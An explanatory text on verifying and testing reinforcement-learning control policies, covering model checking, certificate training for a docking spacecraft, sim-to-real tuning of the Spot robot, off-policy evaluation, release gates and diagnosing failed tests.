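Suppose a drone in clear air has a 90% chance of delivering its package and a 10% chance of coming too close to a tree. Once it is too close, it has a 95% chance of getting back to clear air and a 5% chance of crashing. Write c for the crash probability from clear air and n for the probability once the drone is too close:

c = 0.1n
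n = 0.95c + 0.05

The solution is n ≈ 5.5% and c ≈ 0.55%. The calculation includes every possible flight, even those in which the drone nearly hits a tree many times. PRISM solved the same kind of equations, with many more states, for Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle.

As with that vehicle, the answer is only as accurate as the estimates in the model. If the drone's 5% estimate came from 5 crashes in 100 close encounters, its 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 11.3%. Across that interval, the probability of a crash when starting in clear air ranges from about 0.2% to 1.2%, even if every other number in the model is correct.

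The number of states is also a problem. Robots and vehicles have continuous positions and speeds, so the team has to divide them into ranges. If each number is divided into 20 ranges, a state of four numbers has 160,000 combinations and a state of six has 64 million. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods based on finite models can check the widest variety of properties, but researchers have paid them less attention because they scale badly.

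Dividing the states into cells can also create behaviour that the real system doesn't have. Mandal and colleagues tried a non-probabilistic version on a docking spacecraft. They linked one cell to another if any point in the first could lead to the second, then looked for loops, because a spacecraft caught in a loop would never dock. The grid could contain loops even when the spacecraft would always dock, and making the cells small didn't reliably remove them. The main difficulty arose when the spacecraft was barely moving near the dock.

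### Training a spacecraft controller together with its proof

Mandal and colleagues therefore used a certificate. The task was to steer a 12-kilogram spacecraft to another spacecraft in a two-dimensional simulation. The state had four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The controller set the thrust along each axis, up to 1 newton in either direction.

They wanted to prove that the spacecraft would eventually enter a square docking area with sides of 0.7 metres, would never stray more than a metre outside the square of starting positions, and would never exceed a speed limit that depends on its distance from the dock:

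speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The units are metres and seconds, so the limit at 10 metres is about 0.22 metres per second. The speed limit needed special attention. In 4,000 simulated runs, an ordinary trained controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked every time but kept to the limit in only 5% of runs. Making the network larger didn't reliably fix this. A controller with two layers of 64 neurons kept to it in every run, but one with two layers of 200 did so in only 92%.

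The team used counterexample-guided training, in which the verifier's results become training data:

1. Train an initial controller with reinforcement learning.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together until they meet the conditions at every training point.
3. Use Marabou, a network verifier, to search for any state that breaks a condition.
4. If Marabou finds one, sample points near it, add them to the training data and return to step 2.
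5. Stop when Marabou proves that no counterexample remains, or after 12 hours.

The nearby points in step 4 encourage the networks to correct a whole neighbourhood instead of memorising one state. In step 2, the training penalty for the third condition is

ReLU(0.0001 + V(next state) − V(current state))

If V falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the penalty is zero. If V rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the penalty is 0.0201, which is the rise of 0.02 plus the minimum fall of 0.0001 that training requires at each step. The proof requires a fall of only 0.0000001, so the certificate has some room for error between training points.

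With this loop alone, only 1 of 25 attempts produced a proof, for the smallest starting area. Two changes helped. The first fixed V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so the network didn't have to learn those values and Marabou didn't have to check the second condition. With this change, 12 of 25 attempts produced proofs, but none covered starts more than 3 metres from the dock along either axis.

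The second change divided the journey into stages, each with its own controller. The last controller handles starting points up to 3 metres away. The one before it handles starting points up to 5 metres away, and only has to bring the spacecraft into the region where the last controller's proof applies. With five controllers, the proof covered starting points up to 11 metres away along each axis.

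The fastest run for 11 metres took 5.7 hours in total, and all five attempts at its final training stage succeeded. That success rate overstates how reliable the whole process was, because the team first had to train a 3-metre controller, and only two of five attempts at that succeeded. For each earlier stage, the 5.7-hour total counts only the fastest successful attempt. It leaves out the three attempts that timed out, which used about 36 hours of computing.

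The guarantee that the spacecraft will "eventually" dock is also weak. If −10 is the lowest value V can take, the conditions allow a single controller up to 110 million steps. Simulated controllers of similar size docked in about 50 to 60 steps on average. For a real mission with limited fuel, the property would need to include a deadline. Rounding could also matter, because the required fall in V is a thousand times smaller than the output error that the 2026 competition tolerates.

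### Why the loop can run forever and a safe policy can fail

The training loop is not guaranteed to end. There may be no valid certificate for a network of the chosen size, and fixing the policy in one area may break it in another. Each check can also take a very long time, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The method therefore includes a 12-hour limit. If time runs out, the team has no proof that the policy is safe, but that is not evidence that it is unsafe.

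A verifier can also reject something safe. The verifier of Shakhesi and colleagues splits the region into ever smaller boxes until it can approve each one. They set a minimum box size so that this process ends. If the result for a box of that size is still inconclusive, the verifier returns the middle of the box as a possible counterexample. It may therefore reject a valid barrier function, though it never accepts an invalid one. This is a sensible choice, because a false rejection only leads to more training, while a false acceptance could lead to a crash.

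Chaudhury and colleagues met the same problem with the unicycle. One simple policy reached the goal, and its simulated paths avoided both obstacles, but the boxes from the reachability analysis overlapped an obstacle. A more precise verifier might have proved the policy safe, using more computing time. They also point out that in counterexample-guided training, nobody knows in advance which points to add, or how many, in each round.

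Their response was to train policies that a fast, loose verifier can handle. During every round of training, they used CROWN to compute a box for each time step and added the total volume of the boxes to the training penalty:

penalty = Σₜ Πᵢ (upper boundₜ,ᵢ − lower boundₜ,ᵢ)

The product is over the lengths of a box's sides, and the sum is over the time steps. Other terms penalise boxes that overlap an obstacle or are far from the goal. CROWN's bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights that training can shrink the boxes by adjusting the weights.

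Chaudhury and colleagues trained one policy with a weight of 4 on the volume term and another with a weight of 0.05. Both moved the unicycle in almost the same way, but the boxes were much tighter for the policy with the higher weight. This is good evidence that a policy can become easier to verify without behaving very differently, although it comes from one small task. Volume is also an imperfect measure. A box with sides of 2, 2 and 0.001 has half the volume of a cube with sides of 0.2, yet it is far more likely to overlap an obstacle.

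The penalties make a provable policy more likely but don't guarantee one, so the team still has to check the final network. Chaudhury and colleagues trained entirely through a known model of the vehicle, with no reward from an environment, so the unicycle comparison doesn't show how well the volume penalty would work alongside an ordinary reward. Other researchers have added similar penalties to reinforcement learning.

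### How large a system can be

The proofs in these experiments cover small systems:

| Simulated system | Numbers in the state | Hidden neurons in the policy | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 40 in each of five controllers | It eventually docks, keeps the speed limit and stays in its area |
| Unicycle | 3 | 64 | It reaches the goal and avoids two obstacles over 24 steps |
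| Quadrotor | 6 | 96 | It avoids two obstacles over 20 steps |
| Cart Pole | 4 | No network verified | A safe action always exists inside the barrier |

By comparison, the running policy for the Spot robot receives 48 numbers and makes a thousand decisions in a full training episode. Mandal and colleagues had to simplify even their four-number task. They cut each layer of the original controller from 256 neurons to 20, trained the initial controller from 5 metres away instead of up to 150, removed two inputs that were hard to describe with straight lines, and changed the reward to encourage movements that were easier to verify. The proof applies only to the simplified controller.

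Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU neuron can be on or off. Forty neurons allow about a trillion combinations, so the verifier has to rule out large groups of them at once to finish in a reasonable time. Longer episodes make the problem larger if the verifier has to copy the network for each step. Copying the spacecraft's controller for fifty steps would produce 2,000 neurons, and Mandal and colleagues judged that even the best verifiers couldn't prove docking with that many. Certificates avoid the copies, but Shakhesi and colleagues report that the time their verifier needs still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

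Verifiers work on much larger networks when the question is narrower. The 2026 competition included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But verifying an image classifier typically means checking whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its classification, which involves a single decision and no model of how the world responds.

Network type is becoming less of an obstacle to verification. Manganaris and colleagues write that many verification tools handle only fairly simple networks, while the most capable robot policies use diffusion models or transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. α,β-CROWN's developers say it supports transformers, but it may still be unable to finish a proof about a large robot policy.

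With camera images, it is hard to define the inputs that the proof should cover. For a distance sensor, "a tree between 1 and 3 metres ahead" is a range of numbers. A small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers, and no simple range of pixel values describes every picture of a tree at those distances. A proof that allows each pixel to change slightly covers sensor noise but not the same tree seen from a metre to the left. A fuller proof would need a mathematical model of how scenes become images, and would be only as reliable as that model.

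Further training changes the network's weights, so the team has to repeat the proof. The proof also depends on f, the model of how the world responds, but a team can allow for some error in f. Shakhesi and colleagues suppose that an unknown disturbance can push the state by up to w at each step, and require the barrier function h to stay above its limit by an extra Lw, where L is the fastest rate at which h can change with the state. If L is 5 and w is 0.04, the extra margin is 0.2. A larger w protects against larger errors but makes it harder to find a valid barrier.

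A margin isn't enough if the model leaves out something that causes larger errors than the team allowed for. Silveira and colleagues' first simulator, for example, left out Spot's stopping time. A proof based on it would have been correct for the simulator, but the real robot would still have overshot.

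## Testing on real machines and on logged data

Proofs and simulated tests cover only what the model includes, so the policy must then pass tests based on real-world evidence. For a robot, the team runs the policy on the machine itself. Systems that recommend songs or suggest medical treatments often have no reliable simulator, so the team starts with records of what happened under the current policy.

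### How a simulated pass can mislead

When Miller and colleagues first ran learned policies on the real Spot robot, they noticed that the motors delivered less torque than expected, the legs swung forward more slowly, and the joints overshot their targets. Differences like these can make a robot fall even if it was stable in simulation, because the policy learned its timing from joints that respond differently.

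Delay has a similar effect. Miller and colleagues measured how long commands took to reach Spot's motors and added a delay of 5 milliseconds to the simulator. A joint turning at 25 radians per second, about the top speed in their final model, moves 7 degrees in that time. Sensor noise mattered less. Policies trained without simulated noise transferred well to Spot, although adding realistic noise during training made them more robust. Simulating noise may matter more for a robot with poorer sensors.

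Training can make the effects of simulator errors worse because it favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward in simulation. Suppose a robot is rewarded for speed, and a careful gait reaches 4 metres per second both in simulation and in reality. A sliding gait reaches 4.5 in simulation, where the floor has too little friction, but only 3 in reality. Training will favour the sliding gait, so the policy ends up using the gait that the simulator is most wrong about. The robots that learned to drop a peg and catch it again were exploiting a simulator error in a similar way.

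### Tuning the simulator to match Spot

Replaying a real run in a simulator and comparing the two paths is a poor way to check the simulator for a running robot, because tiny errors accumulate and the paths soon drift apart. Comparing one step at a time avoids the drift, but each simulated step must then start in exactly the robot's state, and Spot's own sensors can't measure all of that state directly.

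Miller and colleagues therefore compared the overall spread of values, ignoring the order of events. They sent Spot four sequences of commands, five times each, including a run at 4 metres per second and random changes of direction. They then gave simulated robots the same commands and used two measures to compare the real and simulated robots' joint positions, joint speeds and policy actions.

The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of values into the other. For a single quantity with n readings from each source, it is the average gap after sorting:

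W = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

If the real knee speeds are 2, 5 and 9 and the simulated ones are 9, 3 and 6, sorting gives gaps of 1, 1 and 0, so W is about 0.67. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If real readings resemble simulated ones as much as they resemble each other, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. Both measures can miss timing errors, because a leg that makes the right movements in the wrong order produces the same set of values. Including joint speeds and actions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

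An optimiser called CMA-ES then adjusted eight simulator settings. In each round, it drew ten combinations of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, scored them, and moved the distribution towards the better ones. Over 100 rounds, it raised the friction from 0 to 0.18 newton-metres in the knees, but only to 0.008 in the hips. The difference is plausible because Spot's knees contain an extra screw mechanism. The optimiser also raised the motors' maximum torque from 70 newton-metres to 97 in one direction and 109 in the other.

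The policy trained in the adjusted simulator raised Spot's top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second. The factory controller reaches 1.6. The new policy could also run with a gait in which all four feet leave the ground at once, which had failed on the real robot before. Miller and colleagues also changed the reward weights slightly, so the new simulator settings may not explain the whole gain. They plot closer agreement in joint movements and torque but do not report how far the two distances fell.

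A higher top speed also doesn't show how often the robot falls. The team tested Spot on soapy plexiglass and showed it recovering from slips, but gave no failure rate for this demonstration. Some mismatch between the simulator and the real robot remained because the simulator left out limits on the robot's power supply.

Another approach is to vary the simulator's settings so widely during training that the real robot's properties fall within the range. This can make a policy slower and less precise. Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who helped with the Spot work, recommends measuring the robot carefully and varying the settings less than people expect. His advice is a practitioner's judgement rather than a finding from a controlled comparison, but the Spot results are consistent with it.

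### From the onboard computer to free running

Hardware tests usually start where a failure can't break anything.

| Stage | What is real | What stops the test |
|---|---|---|
| Processor in the loop | The onboard computer and its software, connected to imitation motors | Missed deadlines, garbled messages or commands outside the motors' limits |
| Injected delay | The same, with late and uneven responses | Loss of control at delays the robot will meet in use |
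| Restrained robot | The whole machine, hanging from a frame or on a tether | Shaking, overheating or movements unlike the simulated ones |
| Supervised trials | The whole machine, moving freely, at low speed first | A fall, a broken safety limit or an operator pressing the stop button |

Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment*, a robot developer's guide, describes the two stages of testing that don't need a moving robot. Menlo connected the control software to an emulator that responded after random delays of roughly 0.4 to 2 milliseconds. This exposed timing errors in the software before any hardware test.

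Menlo's robot nevertheless oscillated severely at startup, and adding reward terms did not solve the problem. The software requested readings from the motors in sequence, but the readings could arrive in a different order. The policy treated old readings as current and corrected errors that no longer existed. If a knee is turning at 10 radians per second, a 10-millisecond-old reading of its angle is wrong by almost 6 degrees. The simulated joints also had too little damping, so the policy had learned movements that let swings build up. Menlo had to correct both faults because fixing either one alone left the robot oscillating.

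In supervised trials, the team should count an operator's intervention as a failure unless it can show that the robot would have recovered. Otherwise, a cautious operator could give a bad policy a perfect record. Even thirty runs without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%, so teams would like simulated runs to provide some of the evidence.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

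Recent studies have compared the two by rebuilding real scenes in a simulator and running the same policies in both. They mostly find that simulators are better at ranking policies than at predicting success rates. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports these results for three policies that stacked dishes:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
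| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.88, and the simulator correctly ranked the weakest policy last. But a pass mark of 60% in simulation would have rejected π0, which never failed in the real tests. A correlation from three policies is also weak evidence, because three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would have a correlation at least that high about 16% of the time.

The gap was smaller in *DREAM* (2026), where simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates over three tasks, and the rates themselves were close. Other researchers replace the physics engine with a neural network that generates video of what the robot would see. *RoboWorld* (2026) did this for eight policies and compared the results with a leaderboard of real trials.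 The correlation was 0.989, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of such methods. The correlation rose with the number of simulated trials, so a small simulated test can be misleading even in a good simulator.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work for reinforcement learning. Most of the policies learned from recorded demonstrations, so they had no opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. A policy trained for millions of steps in a simulator could have learned to exploit them, and testing it in the same simulator would reward it for doing so. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) also warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score.

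A team can correct a biased simulator if it runs some configurations both in simulation and on the robot. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

real success ≈ average simulated success + average (real − simulated) over the paired runs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 40 paired runs, the robot succeeds 30 times and the simulation 26 times, so a correction of 4/40, or 10 points, raises the estimate to 80%. If the two disagreed only in those four pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, compared with 7 for the 40 real runs alone. If they disagreed in 12 pairs, with only the robot succeeding in eight and only the simulation in four, the correction would be the same but its standard error would be almost 9 points. The simulation would then make the estimate less precise than the real runs alone, unless the team gave it less weight. *When the World Is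 the Test Suite* describes SureSim, a method that combines simulated and paired real trials in this general way. When the simulation predicted individual outcomes poorly, more simulated runs did not improve precision.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

A music service can't simulate its listeners reliably, but it has records of what its current policy recommended and whether people listened. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. It uses importance weighting, the method that corrected for the drone's extra windy tests, but applies it to actions instead of weather.

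Each recorded episode gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. An episode's probability also depends on how listeners respond, but that part is the same under both policies and cancels out. This is why the method needs no simulator. Only the policies' own action probabilities remain:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)]

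The estimate is the average of wG over the recorded episodes, where G is the return.

Suppose that the service recommends two songs per session, each either new or familiar. The old policy chooses each kind half the time, and the new policy would choose a new song 80% of the time. The ratio is therefore 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a new song and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a familiar one. In this invented example, people always listen to new songs and skip familiar ones, and the return is the number of songs they hear:

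| Recorded session | Return G | Weight w | wG |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, new | 2 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | 5.12 |
| New, familiar | 1 | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Familiar, new | 1 | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Familiar, familiar | 0 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 |

The last column averages 6.4/4 = 1.6, exactly what the new policy would earn, since it would play two songs, each with an 80% chance of being new. The old policy earned 1.

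Longer episodes cause trouble because the ratios multiply. In this example, the average squared ratio at each step is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36, so the average squared weight after T steps is 1.36ᵀ. Since the average weight is always 1, its variance is 1.36ᵀ − 1. That is 0.85 after two steps, 21 after ten and 468 after twenty. A rough measure of how much information is left is the effective sample size:

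ESS = (Σw)²/Σw² ≈ n/1.36ᵀ

With 10,000 recorded sessions, the effective sample size is about 5,400 for sessions of two steps but only 21 for sessions of twenty. A session with twenty new songs would have a weight of about 12,000, but the old policy would produce such a session only about once in a million sessions. Most estimates would therefore be too low, and a few would be far too high.

The method also needs an old policy that sometimes takes the actions the new one prefers. If the old policy always recommended familiar songs, its records would contain nothing about new songs. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for ranked recommendations fail badly when the old policy never randomises. A team that expects to replace its policy should therefore add a little randomness where that is safe and record the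 probability of every action.

### Releasing only above a lower bound

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes how to use an estimate from logged data to decide whether to release a new policy. A team calculates a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return and releases the policy only if that bound is above the current policy's return.

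The difficulty is that the weights are occasionally enormous. Thomas and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car with 100,000 episodes of 20 steps and returns scaled between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A standard bound that depends on the largest possible value gave a lower limit of −5.8 million, which is useless for a quantity that can't be negative.

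Thomas and colleagues replaced every weighted return above a cap c with c. This can only reduce the average, so a valid lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true one. The bound is the lower counterpart of Dietrich and colleagues' formula, with Y the capped values, V their variance, δ the permitted error and c in place of the largest weight:

average of Y − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

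A low cap discards real returns, while a high cap makes the last term larger. They used 5% of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound. On the same Mountain Car data, this gave a lower bound of 0.154, so the cap made the method usable.

They also tested the gate on website advertising, using a simulator fitted to a large company's records. The current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's clicks per episode was 0.077 after 2 million recorded episodes, just enough to pass, and 0.0803 after 5 million. A busy website can collect that many episodes in weeks, but a robot can't, so *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) rules out these bounds for robotics.

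Testing several candidates on the same records weakens the guarantee, just as picking the best of several seeds does. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) describes a method that uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays in place. The guarantee also assumes that people will respond as they did in the records, which is doubtful for advertising.

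### Where off-policy estimates go wrong

In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) tested how well three estimators worked as gates. They built a film recommender from real ratings and simulated the users so that they would know each policy's true value. One fifth of the films were new, so the old policy had never recommended them. They trained 210 policies with each of two methods, and a policy passed the gate if its estimated value was above the old policy's.

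| Estimator | Worse policies that passed | Better policies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts rewards | 100% and 100% | 0% and 4% |
| Importance weights | 10% and 32% | 78% and 42% |
| Both combined | 72% and 47% | 19% and 21% |

Each cell gives the rates for the two training methods. The reward model was useless as a gate because it overestimated the reward for films it had no data on. Importance weighting rejected more bad policies but also many good ones. These gates used a single estimate with no margin for error. When Kiyohara and colleagues instead required during training that a lower bound on the new policy's value be above 95% of the old policy's value, none of 210 policies fell below that limit. But those policies hardly ever recommended a new film.

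Each recommendation in that experiment was a single step, which makes importance weighting easier. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 patients for one learned policy, so one patient's record effectively determined the weighted estimate. A team can calculate the effective sample size before looking at any outcomes, and *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) supports using it to rank estimates by risk in advance.

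Having many records doesn't protect against confounding, where something that influenced the old decisions also influenced the outcomes. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated learned policies for prescribing drugs to 44,894 stroke patients. Even with only two decisions per patient, the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which learns to predict the new policy's return step by step instead of multiplying weights.

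With a typical reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days raised the figure to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But the reward reflected how ill patients were when they arrived, and sicker patients tended to receive more intensive treatment. Rhee used models to predict the outcome and the penalty from each patient's condition before treatment, then subtracted those predictions. After this adjustment, the improvement fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Rhee estimates that the adjustment may remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect, which is too little to explain the drop. A lower confidence bound would not have revealed this problem, because it accounts for random error but not for a reward that measures the wrong thing.

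### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new policy receives live inputs and chooses actions, but the current controller stays in charge. The team records the new policy's choices, which can reveal missing inputs, slow responses, commands outside safe limits and situations in which the two controllers choose different actions. This is a good way to test the software under real conditions without exposing anyone to the new policy's mistakes.

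Logged data can't show what the new policy's actions would have led to. If a drone's new policy would have turned left and the current autopilot turned right, the recording shows only what happened after the right turn. Every later input in the recording also comes from a flight that the new policy would not have made. Treatment records have the same limit, since they contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received.

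Two policies can agree on nearly every decision and still rarely agree throughout a long episode. If they agree on 99% of decisions, independently at each step, they will agree throughout 82% of 20-step episodes but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step episodes. If the team looks only at the episodes with full agreement, it will probably be looking at the easy ones.

Some policies also need changes before they can run in shadow mode. Spot's running policy receives its own previous output as an input. In shadow mode, that output wouldn't reach the motors, so the joint readings wouldn't match it. Engineers could supply the other controller's commands instead, but the policy wouldn't have produced them. Either way, some strange outputs in shadow mode might never occur when the policy controls the robot.

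### Limited live trials

A limited live trial lets the new policy act in a small share of episodes. The team should choose those episodes at random, so that the new policy doesn't get all the easy cases, such as calm days or loyal customers. The team should also set the stopping rule before the trial and keep the current controller ready to take over.

Episodes run with the new policy are far more informative about it than reweighted episodes recorded under an old one. In the advertising example, the gate needed 2 million recorded episodes to show an improvement. If clicks within an episode were roughly independent, the same formula would typically need only about 33,000 episodes with the new policy in control. A team can therefore use old records to reject obviously bad candidates and a small live trial to decide about a promising one.

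Kiyohara and colleagues spread the trial over two to five releases. A later release can take more risk if the earlier ones did better than required. For example, if the minimum value is 0.95 and the first release earns 1.05, the 0.10 margin allows a lower bound of 0.85 for the second. This suits film recommendations, where a good month can make up for a poor one, but it would be a bad rule for injuries, because a safe first release doesn't make up for a crash in the second.

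Live trials are also a poor way to show that a serious failure is very rare. It takes 2,995 flights to support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of flights crash, and a drone that crashes at exactly that rate would crash about three times on average over those flights. The trial should therefore begin where a crash would do little harm, such as over empty ground, though its results then apply only to flights under similar conditions.

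## Finding the cause of a failed test

After a failed test, it is tempting to add the failed case to the training data and train again. That helps if the policy had too little practice in such cases, but the same failure can have other causes. Suppose the delivery drone hits a tree in a crosswind. At least six faults could explain it:

- Training included very few windy flights.
- The reward makes a risky shortcut worthwhile.
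- The policy gets no reading of the drone's sideways speed.
- The simulator applies every gust twice.
- A bug in the training code taught the network that crashes are harmless.
- The requirement is impossible, because no drone with these motors could hold its course in that wind.

If the policy failed because it had too little training in wind, more windy flights would fix the problem. If the simulator doubles the gusts, those flights would train the policy for unrealistic weather. If the reward favours the shortcut, further training may only make the policy better at taking it. Morgenstein says that most of the struggle in reinforcement learning comes from the hardware, engineering and tooling around the learning, and advises fixing those first. He bases this on experience and gives no count, but Menlo's robot fits his description, as extra reward terms did not stop it from oscillating.

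The team can narrow down the cause in six steps, starting with those that need no new training.

### Steps 1 and 2: replay the episode and look for a way to survive

The team first reruns the episode with the same policy, test configuration and random seed, preferably on the same machine. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) reports that two machines' builds of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, gave results that differed in the last binary digit after a single step. If the outcome changes even on the same machine, the seed may not control all the randomness, or something may carry over from one episode to the next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a network simulator that doesn't empty its queues between episodes.

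If the crash recurs, the team should record what the policy observed at each step, which action it chose and which action the drone carried out. The two actions can differ when a safety filter or a limit on motor commands changes the chosen one. Bista warns that a training program that stores only the chosen action will then learn from an action the drone never carried out.

The next step is to check that the case is solvable, using a stronger policy, a planner or an easier version of the test. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) ran 15,000 simulated driving tests and separated failures that a change to the tested planner could have avoided, about half of the total, from those that only a change independent of the planner could have avoided. The latter can indicate a weakness in the whole class of planner, which adjusting the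 planner's settings won't fix.

A similar comparison can suggest that a sensor is missing. The team writes one control program that can read everything in the simulator and another that receives only the policy's inputs. If the first gets past the tree and the second can't, the policy may lack information it needs. This is only a hint, because the second program may be badly written.

### Steps 3 and 4: compare training seeds and check the reward

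If the team has trained several policies from the same script with different seeds, it can run the failed case on all of them. If only one of five policies fails, that training run was probably unlucky. If all five fail, the cause is probably something they share, such as the reward, the inputs, the simulator or the code. If each policy had only a 50% chance of failing, all five would fail about 3% of the time.

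The team then checks whether the reward favors the behavior they want. Suppose the drone loses 3 points for the extra time it takes to fly around the tree, and 10 points for a crash. If the shortcut ends in a crash one time in five, it loses 2 points on average, so the policy with the highest return takes the shortcut. The detour would have the higher return only if the crash penalty exceeded 15 points. The team can test for this problem by running a scripted pilot that takes the detour and comparing its average return with the policy's. If the policy's return is higher, the fault is in the reward. If it is lower, the reward ranks the two correctly and the policy has failed to learn the better route.

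Morgenstein describes an extreme case in which a walking robot learns to fall because its total reward at every step is negative and falling ends the episode. At −0.1 per step, a full episode of 1,000 steps earns −100, while falling after ten steps earns −1. To fix this, he prefers to add a bonus for staying upright, because he finds a penalty for falling harder to tune.

Bista recommends plotting each part of the reward separately, alongside measurements that the reward leaves out. He also suggests calculating the correlation between reward and those measurements, but warns that a correlation found in normal conditions may not hold under stress. Reward and the other measurements therefore need to be compared separately for the failed cases.

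### Steps 5 and 6: change one factor, then test the training code

Starting from the failed configuration, the team changes one factor at a time and runs enough episodes to tell a real effect from chance. In the drone tests by Senczyszyn and colleagues, the 2 failures in 20 episodes near the cluster of trees could easily be chance. If the trees had no effect, both failures would occur near them, and none in the baseline, about a quarter of the time. For the 9 failures in wind, the corresponding probability is less than one in 1,000. The results therefore show that wind causes failures but give little evidence about the effect of the trees.

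The team should also check how often each condition occurred in training. Failures only in rare conditions suggest that the policy had too little practice in them. If the policy fails in wind that it met thousands of times, more training in that wind is unlikely to help. Bista suggests testing for a missing input by giving the policy the true value from the simulator. This requires training another policy, but if the new one passes, the original probably failed because it lacked that input. Morgenstein often sees this problem with walking robots that have no good estimate of their own velocity. Developers commonly give the policy past readings instead, which he says almost always works less well than an explicit estimate.

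Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that act together, like the two faults in Menlo's robot. If no single change helps, the team should try changing two factors at once.

Simulator errors need a separate check, because every policy trained in the simulator may have adapted to them. Bista recommends running simple scripted policies, including one that does nothing and one that is deliberately bad. For example, if a drone stays on course in a gale under the policy that does nothing, the simulator is wrong.

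Last, the team runs its training code on a problem with a known solution, such as Cart Pole, and compares the result with that of a trusted implementation. It can also check individual calculations. Many algorithms train a network to predict future return, using the target

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′),

where r is the reward, V(s′) is the predicted return from the next state, and d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. Suppose a crash earns −10, the network predicts 50 for the next state, and γ is 0.99. The correct target is −10, because nothing follows a crash. If the code leaves out d, the target is −10 + 49.5 = 39.5, and the network learns that crashing is a good move. The program runs without an error message.

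| Cause | Sign that points to it | Where to return |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training in that situation | Failures occur mainly in conditions that were rare in training, and safe behaviour would earn more | Training, with more such episodes |
| Reward that permits the failure | The failing policy earns more than a safe scripted one | Reward design, then training |
| Missing sensor input | The policy passes when it also receives the true value | Sensors and observations, then training |
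| Simulator error | Scripted policies get impossible results, or the real machine responds differently to the same commands | Simulator, then training and all simulation tests |
| Training-code bug | The code fails on a known problem, or its records disagree with the environment's | Code, then training of every affected candidate |
| Impossible requirement | Even a planner with full information finds no safe course | Requirements, hardware or permitted operating conditions |
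| Unlucky training run | Other seeds pass the same case | Choice of candidate, followed by fresh tests |

### The faults that developers report

In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues compiled the first taxonomy of such faults. They read 329 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers and 432 closed GitHub issues. After excluding general programming errors, framework bugs and unclear cases, they had 27 faults of 11 types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers which of these types they had encountered.

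| Class | Fault types | Share who had met each type |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with the environment | Not advancing it; missing the end of an episode; not resetting or closing it | 37%, 58%, 63% |
| Exploring | No exploration; a poorly chosen amount | 89%, 89% |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule; poor update frequency; wrong network or parameters updated; wrong gradients | 89%, 84%, 84%, 68% |
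| Output layer | Wrong output; wrong activation function | 47%, 58% |

In one of the Stack Overflow questions, a Cart Pole program had stopped improving at a low reward. It never explored other actions because it always took the one its network rated highest. The accepted answer added random actions with probability 2^(−episode/30), which starts at 100% and halves every 30 episodes. Twelve of the 19 respondents called missing exploration both a major fault and hard to fix.

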